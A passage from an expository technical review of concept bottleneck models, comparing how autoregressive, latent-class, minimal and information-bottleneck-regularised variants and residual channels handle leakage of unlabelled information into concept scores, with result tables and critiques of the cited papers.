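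They tested the models on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They defined its 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from the records. Both concept sets were complete. The concept columns below show how often a model got every concept right at once. This measure is demanding because a model that was 97% accurate on each of 112 concepts, with independent errors, would get them all right only about 3% of the time.

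| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
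| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model had the best concept accuracy on both tasks. Its label accuracy was the highest on the hospital records and within a point of the best on the birds. When Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts, the hard models and the independently trained soft model improved, but the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse. Those two still mispredicted some labels after every concept was set to its true value.

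The CUB bird results don't isolate the effect of leakage. The independent soft model and the plain hard model both train their encoders on concepts alone, so leakage cannot explain why the soft model gets all concepts right 48% of the time and the hard model 68%. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes through the data, the two figures are identical. On the birds, the soft models trained for 60 passes and the hard one for 150. The hard models also used a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones used a linear predictor. Some of the advantage of hard concepts on CUB therefore probably comes from longer training and a more flexible predictor.

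CUB also suits an autoregressive encoder unusually well. Majority voting gave every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, so the first few concepts the encoder predicts narrow down the species, and the species determines the rest. The autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right almost exactly as often as it got the species right, which suggests that it was mostly recognising the species and filling in the concepts from that.

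The method is slow. One pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 24, and the bird model needed 200 passes of 83 seconds each, compared with 60 passes of 53 seconds each for the soft models.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids the fixed order. Its encoder assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several hidden groups, and each group has its own probability for each concept. Within a group, the model predicts the concepts independently. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. In the "mostly black" group, black wings and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and in the "mostly pale" group, each has a probability of 0.1. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a person confirms black wings, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first group to 0.9, and the probability of a black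 throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This update is exact and takes one multiplication per group, whereas the autoregressive model has to approximate it by sampling.

In that comparison, hard models were only slightly less accurate than soft ones, even without such a mechanism. A soft model identified the species correctly in 67.5% of CUB photographs, and a hard model in 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the soft model was correct 39.3% of the time and the hard model 38.0%. With the hidden groups, accuracy rose to 72.4% on CUB and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. The concept probabilities also became more trustworthy, as the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency on CUB fell from 2.4 percentage points to 1.1.

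### Sufficient but not minimal

Hard concepts limit what the label predictor receives but don't change the encoder's scores. Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models change the training objective so that each score contains information only about its concept. They point out that the usual concept loss wasn't designed to do this, because it rewards an encoder for making a concept predictable from its score, and a score can do that while carrying any amount of other information.

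Two conditions make the distinction exact. A score Ĉⱼ is sufficient for its concept when it keeps everything the input reveals about that concept:

I(Cⱼ;X|Ĉⱼ) = 0.

It is minimal when, for someone who already knows the concept, it reveals nothing more about the input:

I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0.

The concept loss promotes only sufficiency. If q(cⱼ|ĉⱼ) is the probability that the model assigns to the true concept value on the basis of the score, then

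I(Ĉⱼ;Cⱼ) ≥ H(Cⱼ) + E[log q(cⱼ|ĉⱼ)].

Lowering the cross-entropy raises the right-hand side, which guarantees that the score contains more information about the concept. No term in the loss depends on what else is in the score. In the two-bit example, the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are sufficient for C because they determine C, but I(Ĉ;X|C) is 1 bit. A score with two values, one for each value of C, would be both sufficient and minimal.

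For a score computed from the input alone, the quantity to be penalised is also a difference of two simpler ones:

I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = I(Ĉⱼ;X) − I(Ĉⱼ;Cⱼ).

The conditional mutual information I(Z;X|C) is the information the score Z holds about the input X, minus the part that concerns the concept C. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) had already used the same difference to train ordinary classifiers, with the task label in place of the concept. One advantage of this quantity is that its ideal value is zero, and anything above that is information the concept or label doesn't account for. An ordinary information bottleneck penalises I(Z;X), whose value doesn't show how much of the information is unnecessary. Minimal CBMs apply the conditional penalty to each concept score separately, so a score for wing colour is penalised for additional information about the beak or the species.

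### From a divergence to a distance

Computing the penalty exactly would require p(ĉⱼ|cⱼ), the distribution of scores over all images that share a concept value. For the concept "black wings", this means averaging over every image with black wings and, separately, over every image without them. Minimal CBMs replace this distribution with a simple one, r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ), which the paper calls a representation head. It predicts the score from the concept, the reverse of an ordinary concept head. Fischer's objective has the same component, called the backward encoder.

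The replacement gives an upper bound. Written out,

I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = E[KL(p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))] − E[KL(p(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) ‖ r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))].

The second term measures how badly the head fits the true distribution of scores. Because a KL divergence is never negative, dropping that term can only make the right-hand side larger:

I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ E[KL(p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))].

The variational information bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues has a similar bound, but compares every encoder output with the same fixed distribution. It therefore penalizes a score for carrying any information, including information about its own concept. Here the comparison distribution depends on the concept value, so a score can move from "absent" to "present" without penalty as long as the concept changes too.

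The bound becomes very simple if both distributions are Gaussian with fixed spreads. Let the encoder output a mean μⱼ(x) and add noise to it, and let the representation head be centred on a target t(cⱼ) with spread s. The KL divergence is then

(μⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))² / 2s² + a constant.

Training can change only the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target for the true concept value. For yes-or-no concepts, the targets are 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", which a sigmoid would convert to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. An appendix describes using a small learned network instead of these fixed numbers.

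In the notation used for joint training earlier, the full loss for one example is

L_Y(f(ĉ), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(ĉⱼ, cⱼ) + γ Σⱼ (μⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))².

The first term rewards a correct label, the second makes each score sufficient for its concept, and the third reduces the information the score carries beyond that concept. With γ = 0, the objective trains an ordinary joint model with noisy scores. The third term needs no extra annotation, because the concept loss already requires the true value of every concept.

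The noise makes it harder for the encoder to convey U through tiny differences in the scores. Without it, an encoder could place the two kinds of image with C = 1 at 2.999 and 3.001, incur almost no penalty, and still reveal U to a precise enough label predictor. With noise during training, if the two means are a tenth of the noise's standard deviation apart, the best possible guess at U from that score is right only 52% of the time. For the guess to be right 98% of the time, the means have to be four standard deviations apart, which makes the squared-distance penalty 1,600 times as large. The ordinary concept loss uses noiseless scores, so the scores of 0.001 and 0.002 in the previous section could encode U with almost no increase in that loss.

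### Editing a minimal score

The representation head also determines which value to put in during an intervention. Koh and colleagues had used percentiles of the training scores for this. In a minimal model, a person sets a concept's score to 3 to mark it as present or −3 to mark it as absent.

This substitution is justified if the score is minimal, because the distribution of scores is then the same for all images with the same concept value. The head's value for "present" is therefore the value the encoder would have produced for this image if it had recognised the concept, and the correction removes nothing that should be in the score. In the two-bit example, both images with C = 1 now have scores near 3, so a user who confirms the concept changes almost nothing. With a weak penalty, the scores may still be widely scattered around their targets, and moving one of them to exactly 3 discards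 whatever caused the scatter.

### What the penalty costs

Almudévar and colleagues tested the models on five data sets, including CUB and MPI3D. MPI3D is a collection of images of a robot arm moving an object, in which features such as the object's colour, shape and size vary independently. This independence is useful for studying leakage because a score for one feature should not reveal anything about another.

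The Uncertainty Reduction Ratio measures leakage as the proportion of uncertainty removed instead of a number of bits. In the two-bit example, one bit of uncertainty about U remains once C is known. The four-valued score removes all of it, giving a ratio of 1, and a score fixed by C alone removes none, giving a ratio of 0. Using a proportion makes it easier to compare leakage about a property that has two possible values with leakage about one that has forty.

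The ratio applies to the encoder's scores before any rounding or sampling. This is the right place to measure soft models, since their label predictor receives those same scores. In a hard model, which passes on only yes-or-no values, the ratio also counts information that never reaches the label predictor. A high ratio for a hard model therefore shows that its displayed scores are hard to interpret, but not that its predictions depend on the leaked information.

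The strongest penalty reduced task accuracy from 100% to 24.9% on MPI3D, but only from 77.4% to 73.5% on CUB.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that when the concepts don't determine the label, any accuracy beyond what the concepts support must come from other information in the scores. The method was meant to remove that information, so they don't count these losses as a defect. On this view, the 100% accuracy on MPI3D was not evidence of a good concept model, because it came from a network that predicted the label from the image and also output some concepts.

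This reasoning is sound where the concept set is incomplete, and a fall of 75 points is hard to explain in any other way. It fits less well where the concepts nearly determine the label, as CUB's full set of voted concepts does. A strict penalty can lower accuracy even then, because leaky scores carry information about other concepts that makes up for the encoder's mistakes, and the penalty removes it. Some of the 3.9 points lost on CUB may therefore come from imperfect concept estimates rather than missing concepts. Galliamov and colleagues, who penalise all the information the scores hold about the input, report higher accuracy.

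The objective also takes the concept labels as given. When a majority-voted CUB label marks hidden wings as black, the target score is still 3, and the encoder gets closest to it by recognising the species. Its score may then be minimal with respect to the voted label without reflecting what the photograph shows.

### Does a score of 0.6 count as leakage?

The examples so far have assumed that the image is enough to determine whether a concept is present, but often it isn't. A bird's legs may be under water, or a shadow on an x-ray may or may not be a bone spur. Suppose the concept is present in 60% of images like a certain one. A calibrated encoder should output 0.6 for that image, which raises the question of whether a strict definition of leakage allows that output.

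Take a data set with two equally common kinds of photograph. The concept is present in 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and the encoder correctly outputs 0.6 or 0.4. The score reveals which kind of photograph it came from, so I(Ĉ;X) = 1 bit. The concept is present in half of all photographs, so H(C) = 1 bit, and knowing the kind of photograph reduces this only to 0.971 bits. The score therefore holds 0.029 bits about the concept, and

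I(Ĉ;X|C) = 1 − 0.029 = 0.971 bits.

By this definition, almost all the information in a perfectly calibrated score is leakage. Rounding does not help, because turning 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0 still reveals the kind of photograph. A constant score would have no leakage, but it would also contain no information about the concept.

Fischer explains why this is unavoidable. A representation can hold all the information about its target and nothing else only if the input determines the target. Otherwise, a sufficient score has to distinguish more likely cases from less likely ones, which requires information about the input that the true label does not contain. Mistakes add such information too. An encoder that outputs yes or no and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction still has I(Ĉ;X|C) of about 0.29 bits, because its mistakes depend on the image.

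Minimal CBMs' training penalty behaves better than the quantity it stands in for. For the image that shows the concept 60% of the time, a score of 3 gives a squared distance to the target of either 0 or 36, depending on whether the concept is present. Other scores compare as follows.

| Score | Squared distance if present | Squared distance if absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 36 | 14.4 |
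| 0.6 | 5.76 | 12.96 | 8.64 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −3 | 36 | 0 | 21.6 |

The average is lowest at a score of 0.6. In general, the best score is 3(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the concept is present. (The match between score and probability at 0.6 is a coincidence; p = 0.8 gives 1.8.) With fixed targets, then, even a very strong penalty pushes an uncertain score towards a rescaled version of the correct probability rather than to one extreme, and it penalises anything unrelated to that probability. This seems to be what most people who object to leakage want, although it is not what I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = 0 requires.

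The result depends on the targets staying fixed. If training could move them, it could lower the penalty by moving the targets for "present" and "absent" closer together, and only the concept and task losses would keep them apart. The result also depends on the encoder not memorising its training data. Fischer points out that common image data sets give each distinct image a single label, so within the training set the input does determine the target. A large enough network can then place every training image exactly at 3 or −3, including the blurred ones, and may make equally confident predictions for blurred images it has not seen.

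A calibrated score can still contain information about the label that its concept does not. Leg colour is often uncertain in photographs of birds on water, so a score of 0.6 for "orange legs" hints that the bird is a duck. Lockhart and colleagues built an extreme case in which uncertainty about the concept almost completely revealed the label. The squared-distance penalty would not remove the hint, because the score that minimises the penalty reflects the same uncertainty. Havasi and colleagues' hard models limit how much the label predictor can use the hint, because they average over the possible concept values. They treat a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of orange legs and a 40% chance of another colour, so the label predictor cannot treat 0.6 itself as a sign of water.

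*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage more narrowly, as the information that soft concepts provide about the label once the hard concepts are known. If the hard concepts are the true concept labels and the task depends only on them, a score of 0.6 adds no information about the task label, so it does not count as leakage. The hint about swimming does count, because it helps to identify the species. If the hard concepts are instead the encoder's own rounded outputs, uncertainty about a concept also counts, because 0.6 and 0.95 both round to 1 and the difference between them is useful to any predictor that weights concepts by their reliability.

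Someone reading the score also needs to know where the uncertainty comes from. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that a single probability doesn't show whether the image is ambiguous to anyone or the model has learned too little about similar images. A minimal score of 0.6 could reflect either case. Mukherjee and colleagues' model gives each concept a range of probabilities. They estimate the uncertainty due to limited learning from the disagreement between several concept predictors. They estimate the ambiguity of the image from a separate output, which they train to match the disagreement among human annotators where they have that data. They suggest sending ambiguous images to a person and collecting more training data for unfamiliar ones.

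## The case that compression costs no accuracy

Almudévar and colleagues accept lower accuracy to get clean concept scores, but Galliamov and colleagues expect accuracy to improve. Both groups penalise information in the scores, but Galliamov and colleagues define leakage as spurious or task-irrelevant information, not as everything beyond the concept label. Spurious or irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a photograph, can help a network memorise its training images but not classify new ones, so removing them should make predictions more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

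### One objective, two losses

Let Z be the features that the image network computes just before the concept layer. The usual information bottleneck would compress Z, which would limit the concept scores only indirectly. Galliamov and colleagues put the penalty on the scores themselves, so that it applies however much information Z holds. They maximise

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ).

The paper uses one symbol for both the true concepts, C, and the predicted scores, Ĉ, and the difference matters in the first term of the objective. If the symbol means the scores throughout, the first term is I(Z;Ĉ). This equals I(X;Ĉ), because Z is a fixed function of the image X and the scores depend on the image only through Z. The objective is then I(Ĉ;Y) + (1 − β) I(X;Ĉ), which rewards information about the image whenever β is below 1. In training, however, the first term becomes the ordinary concept loss,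 which compares the scores with the annotators' labels. The first term therefore makes more sense as I(Ĉ;C), the information the scores hold about the true concepts.

Both trainable versions need noisy scores. Two small added layers output a mean and a spread σ for each concept, and the model samples the concept's score from these, as in the variational information bottleneck.

The estimator-based loss keeps the penalty explicit:

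L_Y + L_C + β I(X;Ĉ).

The usual label and concept losses stand in for the first two terms of the objective, and the entropies of the label and the concepts drop out as constants. That is correct for the true labels but not necessarily for the scores, so Galliamov and colleagues measured the scores' entropy and found that it settled early in training. They estimate I(X;Ĉ) by sampling, following Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* For a score ĉ drawn for an image x, the estimate is

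log p(ĉ|x) − log [average of p(ĉ|x′) over randomly chosen training images x′].

This is large if few other images would produce the same score, and near zero if most would.

The bounded loss avoids the estimate. It writes the penalty as β[H(Ĉ) − H(Ĉ|X)], replaces H(Ĉ|X) with H(Ĉ|Z), and merges the result with the first term of the objective. It then replaces H(Ĉ) with H(Ĉ|Z), which is never larger. The loss to minimise is

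L_Y + (1 − β) [L_C − H(Ĉ|Z)].

For Gaussian scores, H(Ĉ|Z) is a constant plus the sum of log σ over the concepts. The loss therefore rewards noise, which limits how much a score can convey. But a larger β does not mean more compression in this version, because the factor 1 − β multiplies both the concept loss and the reward for noise. Raising β weakens both relative to the label loss, and at β = 1 only the label loss is left.

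With the bounded loss as derived, training was unstable and the label accuracy of a soft joint model on CUB fell from 70.8% to 60.8%. Galliamov and colleagues suspected that the entropy term's gradient was damaging the image network. Clipping large gradients raised accuracy only to 66.3%. Stopping the entropy term's gradient before it reached the image network raised accuracy to 72.6%, about the same as with the estimator-based loss. They used this fix in their main experiments, so the entropy term directly adjusts only the small layers on top, and the concept and label losses train the image features.

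### Which information the penalty removes

Suppose the input in the two-bit example also includes a third coin flip, V, that is independent of the concept and the label. The table gives the objective's value for four possible scores at β = 0.5, the setting Galliamov and colleagues chose.

| The score carries | I(Ĉ;C) | I(Ĉ;Y) | I(X;Ĉ) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
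| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C and U | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, U and V | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The representation with the best score carries C and U. The objective subtracts β for every bit about the image, so any positive β removes V, which adds nothing to the score. U incurs the same penalty but adds a full bit about the label, so it stays as long as β is below 1. Galliamov and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 0.9. In that range, the ideal objective removes irrelevant detail and keeps the unnamed information that most improves accuracy.

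Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that penalising the total information while rewarding information about the label indirectly penalises I(X;Ĉ|Y), the information that the label does not account for. For a score that carries the results of all three coins, I(X;Ĉ|Y) is 1 bit, from V. The penalty in Minimal CBMs, I(X;Ĉ|C), would apply to 2 bits, from U and V.

The two penalties also differ in how strong they can be. Raising β above 1 would remove U, but above 2 the best score in the example carries no information, because the penalty on I(X;Ĉ) also applies to information about the concept. The bounded loss isn't valid for β above 1, because it starts to reward concept errors. A penalty on I(X;Ĉ|C) doesn't penalize information about C, so a designer can make it as strong as they like without causing the ideal score to lose the concept.

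### The generalisation argument

Galliamov and colleagues support their prediction with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound treats the trained weights as a draw from a distribution Q and compares Q with a distribution P chosen before training. With N training examples, it holds with a chosen level of confidence that

loss on new data ≤ training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + K) / 2N],

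where K depends only on N and the confidence level. The less the weights depend on the training data, the smaller the KL term and the tighter the guarantee.

The argument takes the penalty on I(X;Ĉ) as a penalty on KL(Q‖P), so that the regularised model has a smaller KL term than the plain one, by some amount Δ. Its training loss can then be higher by at most βΔ. The square root falls by at least Δ / (2√(2NA)), where A is the plain model's KL plus K. The guarantee therefore improves if

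β < 1 / (2√(2NA)).

CUB has 4,796 training images in this setup. At 95% confidence, β would have to be below about 0.002 even if the plain model's KL were zero. The experiments used 0.5, about 250 times that limit, and a trained network's KL would lower the limit further. The theorem also compares guarantees, and a model with a better guarantee may still do worse on new data.

The step from I(X;Ĉ) to the weights is also doubtful. Galliamov and colleagues base it on *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017). That paper assumes a particular kind of random noise in the weights and shows that if a network's weights contain little information about the training data, its representations contain little information about the input. The argument for concept models depends on the converse, that compressing the scores reduces the information in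 the weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a counterexample to this kind of reasoning, in which an encoder compresses its input and still overfits.

Their bound therefore includes a second term, the information the encoder holds about its training set. Across 540 image classifiers, the lowest I(X;Z) in any layer had a correlation of 0.72 with the gap between training and test loss, while a measure combining both terms had a correlation of 0.85. Compression may well help a concept model generalise, but the theory does not guarantee it at the penalty weights used.

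### Accuracy on three data sets

Besides CUB, Galliamov and colleagues used AwA2, which has 37,322 images of 50 animal species and 45 visible concepts, and aPY, which has about 15,000 images in 32 varied classes. They trained the image network only on CUB and used fixed, precomputed image features for the other two.

They added the penalties to hard and soft models with joint or independent training, and to three newer designs. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained for interventions, and AR-CBM is the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues. Each cell below gives the label accuracy of the plain model, then the bounded version, then the estimator-based version.

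| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.4 / 65.5 | 85.3 → 84.5 / 85.6 | – |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 68.9 / 69.1 | 83.6 → 82.3 / 83.4 | – |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.7 / 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.8 / 87.4 | 79.7 → 85.0 / 86.0 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 → 64.3 / 64.6 | 85.2 → 84.7 / 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.5 / 84.8 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 74.1 / 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 / 88.3 | 86.3 → 87.3 / 86.8 |
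| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.8 / 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.4 / 88.6 | 86.9 → 86.8 / 87.7 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.7 / 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.6 / 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.1 / 87.9 |
| Black box | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |

On CUB, accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, and concept accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The largest gains were on aPY, where both soft models improved by at least five points. Several regularised models also beat the black box there, but so did the plain IntCEM and AR-CBM, which suggests that the black box was a weak baseline.

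On AwA2, label accuracy fell in 7 of 14 comparisons and concept accuracy in 12. Galliamov and colleagues say the data set is too easy to leave much room for improvement. The label differences may also be mostly chance. In a separate test with the same β, the two regularised soft joint models reached 88.5% and 88.3%, which is 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than in the table, and most of the changes on AwA2 are smaller than these gaps.

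Two details make the CUB gains harder to interpret. Galliamov and colleagues reproduced the plain models' published accuracies to within one standard deviation but reported the published figures, so the comparisons do not come from matched runs. Training length also affected accuracy more than the penalty did. The plain soft joint model rose from 70.8% to 79.5% when trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100. The penalties still helped, with the bounded version reaching 80.6% and the estimator-based version 81.0%.

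### Impurity and corrections

The evidence on leakage comes from two impurity scores. The oracle impurity score tests how well each concept's score predicts the true value of every other concept, and compares this with how well the true concepts predict one another. It is zero when the two match. The niche impurity score measures how well a concept can be predicted from scores that should have little to do with it. A value of 50 means the prediction is no better than chance.

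Galliamov and colleagues also removed half the concepts, either a random half or the half most informative about the label. The second test rewards leakage the most. These are the oracle scores on CUB for plain models and for the same models with the bounded loss.

| Model | All concepts | Random half removed | Most informative half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 3.77 → 3.58 | 12.31 → 12.63 | 14.27 → 14.01 |
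| Soft, joint | 4.69 → 2.01 | 12.97 → 10.95 | 16.29 → 13.26 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 → 6.15 | 18.31 → 14.07 | 20.85 → 17.22 |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 → 2.84 | 12.58 → 10.17 | 14.16 → 10.96 |

The penalty more than halved the soft joint model's impurity when every concept was present, and the model's niche score fell from 66.3 to 62.3. The penalty made almost no difference to the hard independent model. Removing concepts raised the soft joint model's impurity far above the plain model's 4.69 even with the penalty, so missing concepts affected impurity much more than the penalty did. Both scores measure information about other concepts, so a fall in impurity doesn't show that a model has stopped passing on unnamed information about the label.

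The scores for the other two data sets are less reliable. The plain ProbCBM and AR-CBM have identical results on CUB and AwA2, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. Every average for aPY is also within 0.1 of the corresponding AwA2 figure, although the data sets contain different images.

Galliamov and colleagues then corrected groups of related concepts in random order. Accuracy rose steadily for the regularised models but dipped partway through for the plain soft joint model. Hard models started lower and improved slowly at first, but became accurate once most groups were correct.

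The soft joint model on CUB averaged 54.4% accuracy over the whole series of corrections without a penalty, 65.6% with the bounded loss and 64.6% with the estimator-based loss. These averages do not fit the rest of the results, because a model that starts at 72.7% and only improves cannot average 65.6%. On AwA2 the averages were 84.8%, 91.5% and 92.2%, which are consistent with steady improvement in the regularised models.

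Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some of the CUB concepts with random ones. With 32 of the 112 replaced, the regularised models were still more accurate, at 52.9% and 51.2% against 46.1%. With 64 replaced, they were slightly less accurate, at 30.5% and 29.3% against 32.1%. Galliamov and colleagues see this sensitivity as useful because it could help a designer choose between two sets of concept annotations.

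### Some models compressed less

If the penalty works as intended, the regularised scores should contain less information about the image. Galliamov and colleagues checked this by plotting estimates of I(X;Ĉ) against I(Ĉ;Y) during training, a plot called the information plane. As they had predicted, IntCEM's scores held less information about the image with the penalty than without it, and roughly the same amount about the label. The results for AR-CBM were noisy. Its scores held more information about the label but showed no clear compression.

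In the soft joint model, the penalty had the opposite effect. Both the scores and the features Z contained more information about the image with the penalty than without it. Yet the model's impurity more than halved on CUB, and its accuracy rose on CUB and aPY.

Galliamov and colleagues argue that plain models "over-compress", discarding features that would help predict the label. They argue that regularised models first become more expressive and then drop only what is irrelevant. They cite the regularised models' higher I(Ĉ;Y), better accuracy and lower impurity as evidence.

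This describes the outcome but does not explain how the penalty produced it. If plain models do badly because they keep too little information about the image, penalising that information should lower their accuracy further. Something else in the regularised models must have raised accuracy, possibly the noise or the extra layers. Noise in a hidden layer can reduce overfitting by itself.

The total, I(X;Ĉ), can rise while leakage falls, because it is the sum of I(Ĉ;C) and I(X;Ĉ|C). A regularised model might hold more information about its concepts and less about everything else. Galliamov and colleagues did not report the two parts separately, and the soft joint model's concept accuracy rose by at most half a point. The estimates are also uncertain. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that mutual information can be infinite in a network without noise, so researchers usually add noise to measure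 it, and the result depends on how much they add.

Across six values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, the soft joint model's label accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, with no clear trend on any of the three data sets. Galliamov and colleagues called the results inconclusive and chose 0.5. A weak penalty may be enough to produce the whole gain, or the gain may come from the noise and added layers that all the regularised models share. The simplest test would be to train the estimator-based model with its noise and extra layers but with β set to zero, but their results do not include this comparison.

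## The case for a residual kept separate from the concepts

Galliamov and colleagues' penalty leaves U in the concept scores whenever U helps to predict the label, while Almudévar and colleagues' penalty removes U and loses the accuracy it provides. Other researchers want both clean concept scores and that accuracy, so they give U a separate channel, the residual R. A reader can then treat each score as a measure of the concept it is named after, while knowing that part of the prediction comes from an unlabelled source. This requires R to contain only information that the concepts lack, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

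### Ways to add a residual

A hybrid CBM learns its concept scores and its extra, unlabelled units together. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the extra units improve accuracy when the concept set is incomplete but make the bottleneck harder to interpret. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) introduced an early jointly trained version, whose label predictor is a weighted sum of the labelled and unlabelled units, with weights that a network computes for each image. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) counts these weights as part of the residual too, because they also carry information from the image.

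Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that someone has already trained.

1. For each concept, a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's feature space that best separates images with the concept from images without it. Fifty pairs of images are enough.
2. An image's position along each direction is its concept score, and a sparse linear predictor turns the scores into a label prediction.
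3. With all of this fixed, a second linear predictor reads the network's full features and adds its output to the first predictor's.

Training first fits the concepts to the label, then fits the residual to what the concepts don't explain. A user can also drop the residual to see the prediction from the concepts alone. On CIFAR-100, the original network was 70.1% accurate, the concepts alone 52.0%, and the concepts with the residual 68.0%. On CUB, the figures were 61.2%, 58.8% and 61.0%.

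A residual fitted last can still overlap with the concepts, because its input includes all the features, even those that reveal the concepts. It can therefore learn to cancel the concept encoder's errors. In the earlier knee example, the encoder scored an artefact as a bone spur, which raised the predicted severity from 0.8 to 1.7. Suppose the residual has learned to subtract 0.9 from the prediction for images with that kind of artefact. The prediction is now right, but if a radiologist corrects the spur score, the residual still subtracts 0.9 and the predicted severity falls to −0.1.

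Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual changed predictions only where the concepts alone gave the wrong label, but they warned that it could dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, added the same kind of residual to models that had responded poorly to corrections. This improved accuracy slightly but did not make corrections more helpful.

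Debot and Marra show that these designs, and concept embedding models as well, share one structure:

p(y|x) = Σ p(ĉ|x) p(r|x) p(y|ĉ, r),

where the sum runs over all values of the concepts and the residual. In a concept embedding model, the residual is the set of "present" and "absent" vectors. The structure also appears outside image classification, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a large and lasting loss of capability when such a language model has no residual.

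### When the residual repeats the concepts

In the two-bit example, a residual that copies both bits predicts the label as well as R = U, so both give the same task loss. The copy may well be easier to learn, because image features that identify the label tend to reveal the named concepts too. With the copy, the label predictor can ignore Ĉ, so the concept scores may be accurate without explaining the prediction.

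Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that a large residual can make correcting concepts ineffective. They trained bird classifiers on 22 of CUB's concepts. With 20 residual units, label accuracy rose as they corrected concepts, but with 500 it hardly changed however many they corrected, unless they had trained the model to respond to corrections.

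A simple remedy is to switch the whole residual off at random during training, so that the label predictor must be able to predict from the concepts alone. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that switching it off more often made the concepts more important to the prediction. But whenever the residual is on, the predictor can still rely on it entirely. Debot and Marra tried the same technique and found that it reduced reliance on the residual only as far as it could without lowering accuracy.

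### Correlation is too weak a test

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, made the first systematic comparison of ways to remove the overlap. In their models, an image network feeds two layers, one for the concepts and one for a residual of up to 64 units.

They use what they call semi-independent training. The concept layer learns only from concept labels, as in independent training. The residual r and the label predictor f learn together, with the true concepts as the predictor's other input:

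minimise Σ L_Y(f(c, r(x)), y) + γ × (overlap between concepts and residual).

Fully independent training isn't possible because the residual has no labels of its own and has to be trained on the task loss. Joint training would let the task loss influence the concept scores too, which could then also leak extra information and make it harder to tell what the residual contributes.

Whitening, one of the methods compared, changes the architecture and needs no penalty. It puts the concept and residual outputs for a batch of images side by side in one table, subtracts each column's average, and then mixes the columns so that no two are correlated and all have the same variance. An iterative procedure does this approximately, and stopping it after a couple of steps keeps training stable. But whitening also removes correlations between concepts. Black wings and a black throat often occur together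 in birds, so accurate scores for the two should be correlated.

The cross-correlation penalty multiplies each concept output by each residual output, averages the products over the batch, and penalises the squares of these averages. It does not constrain how the concepts relate to each other. The printed formula omits pairs with the same index, so the first residual unit could copy the first concept without penalty. This may be a notation error, because any residual unit could overlap with any concept.

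Both methods detect only linear relationships, so they can completely miss a residual's dependence on the concepts, as with R = (1 + C)(2U − 1) in the two-bit example.

| C | U | Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
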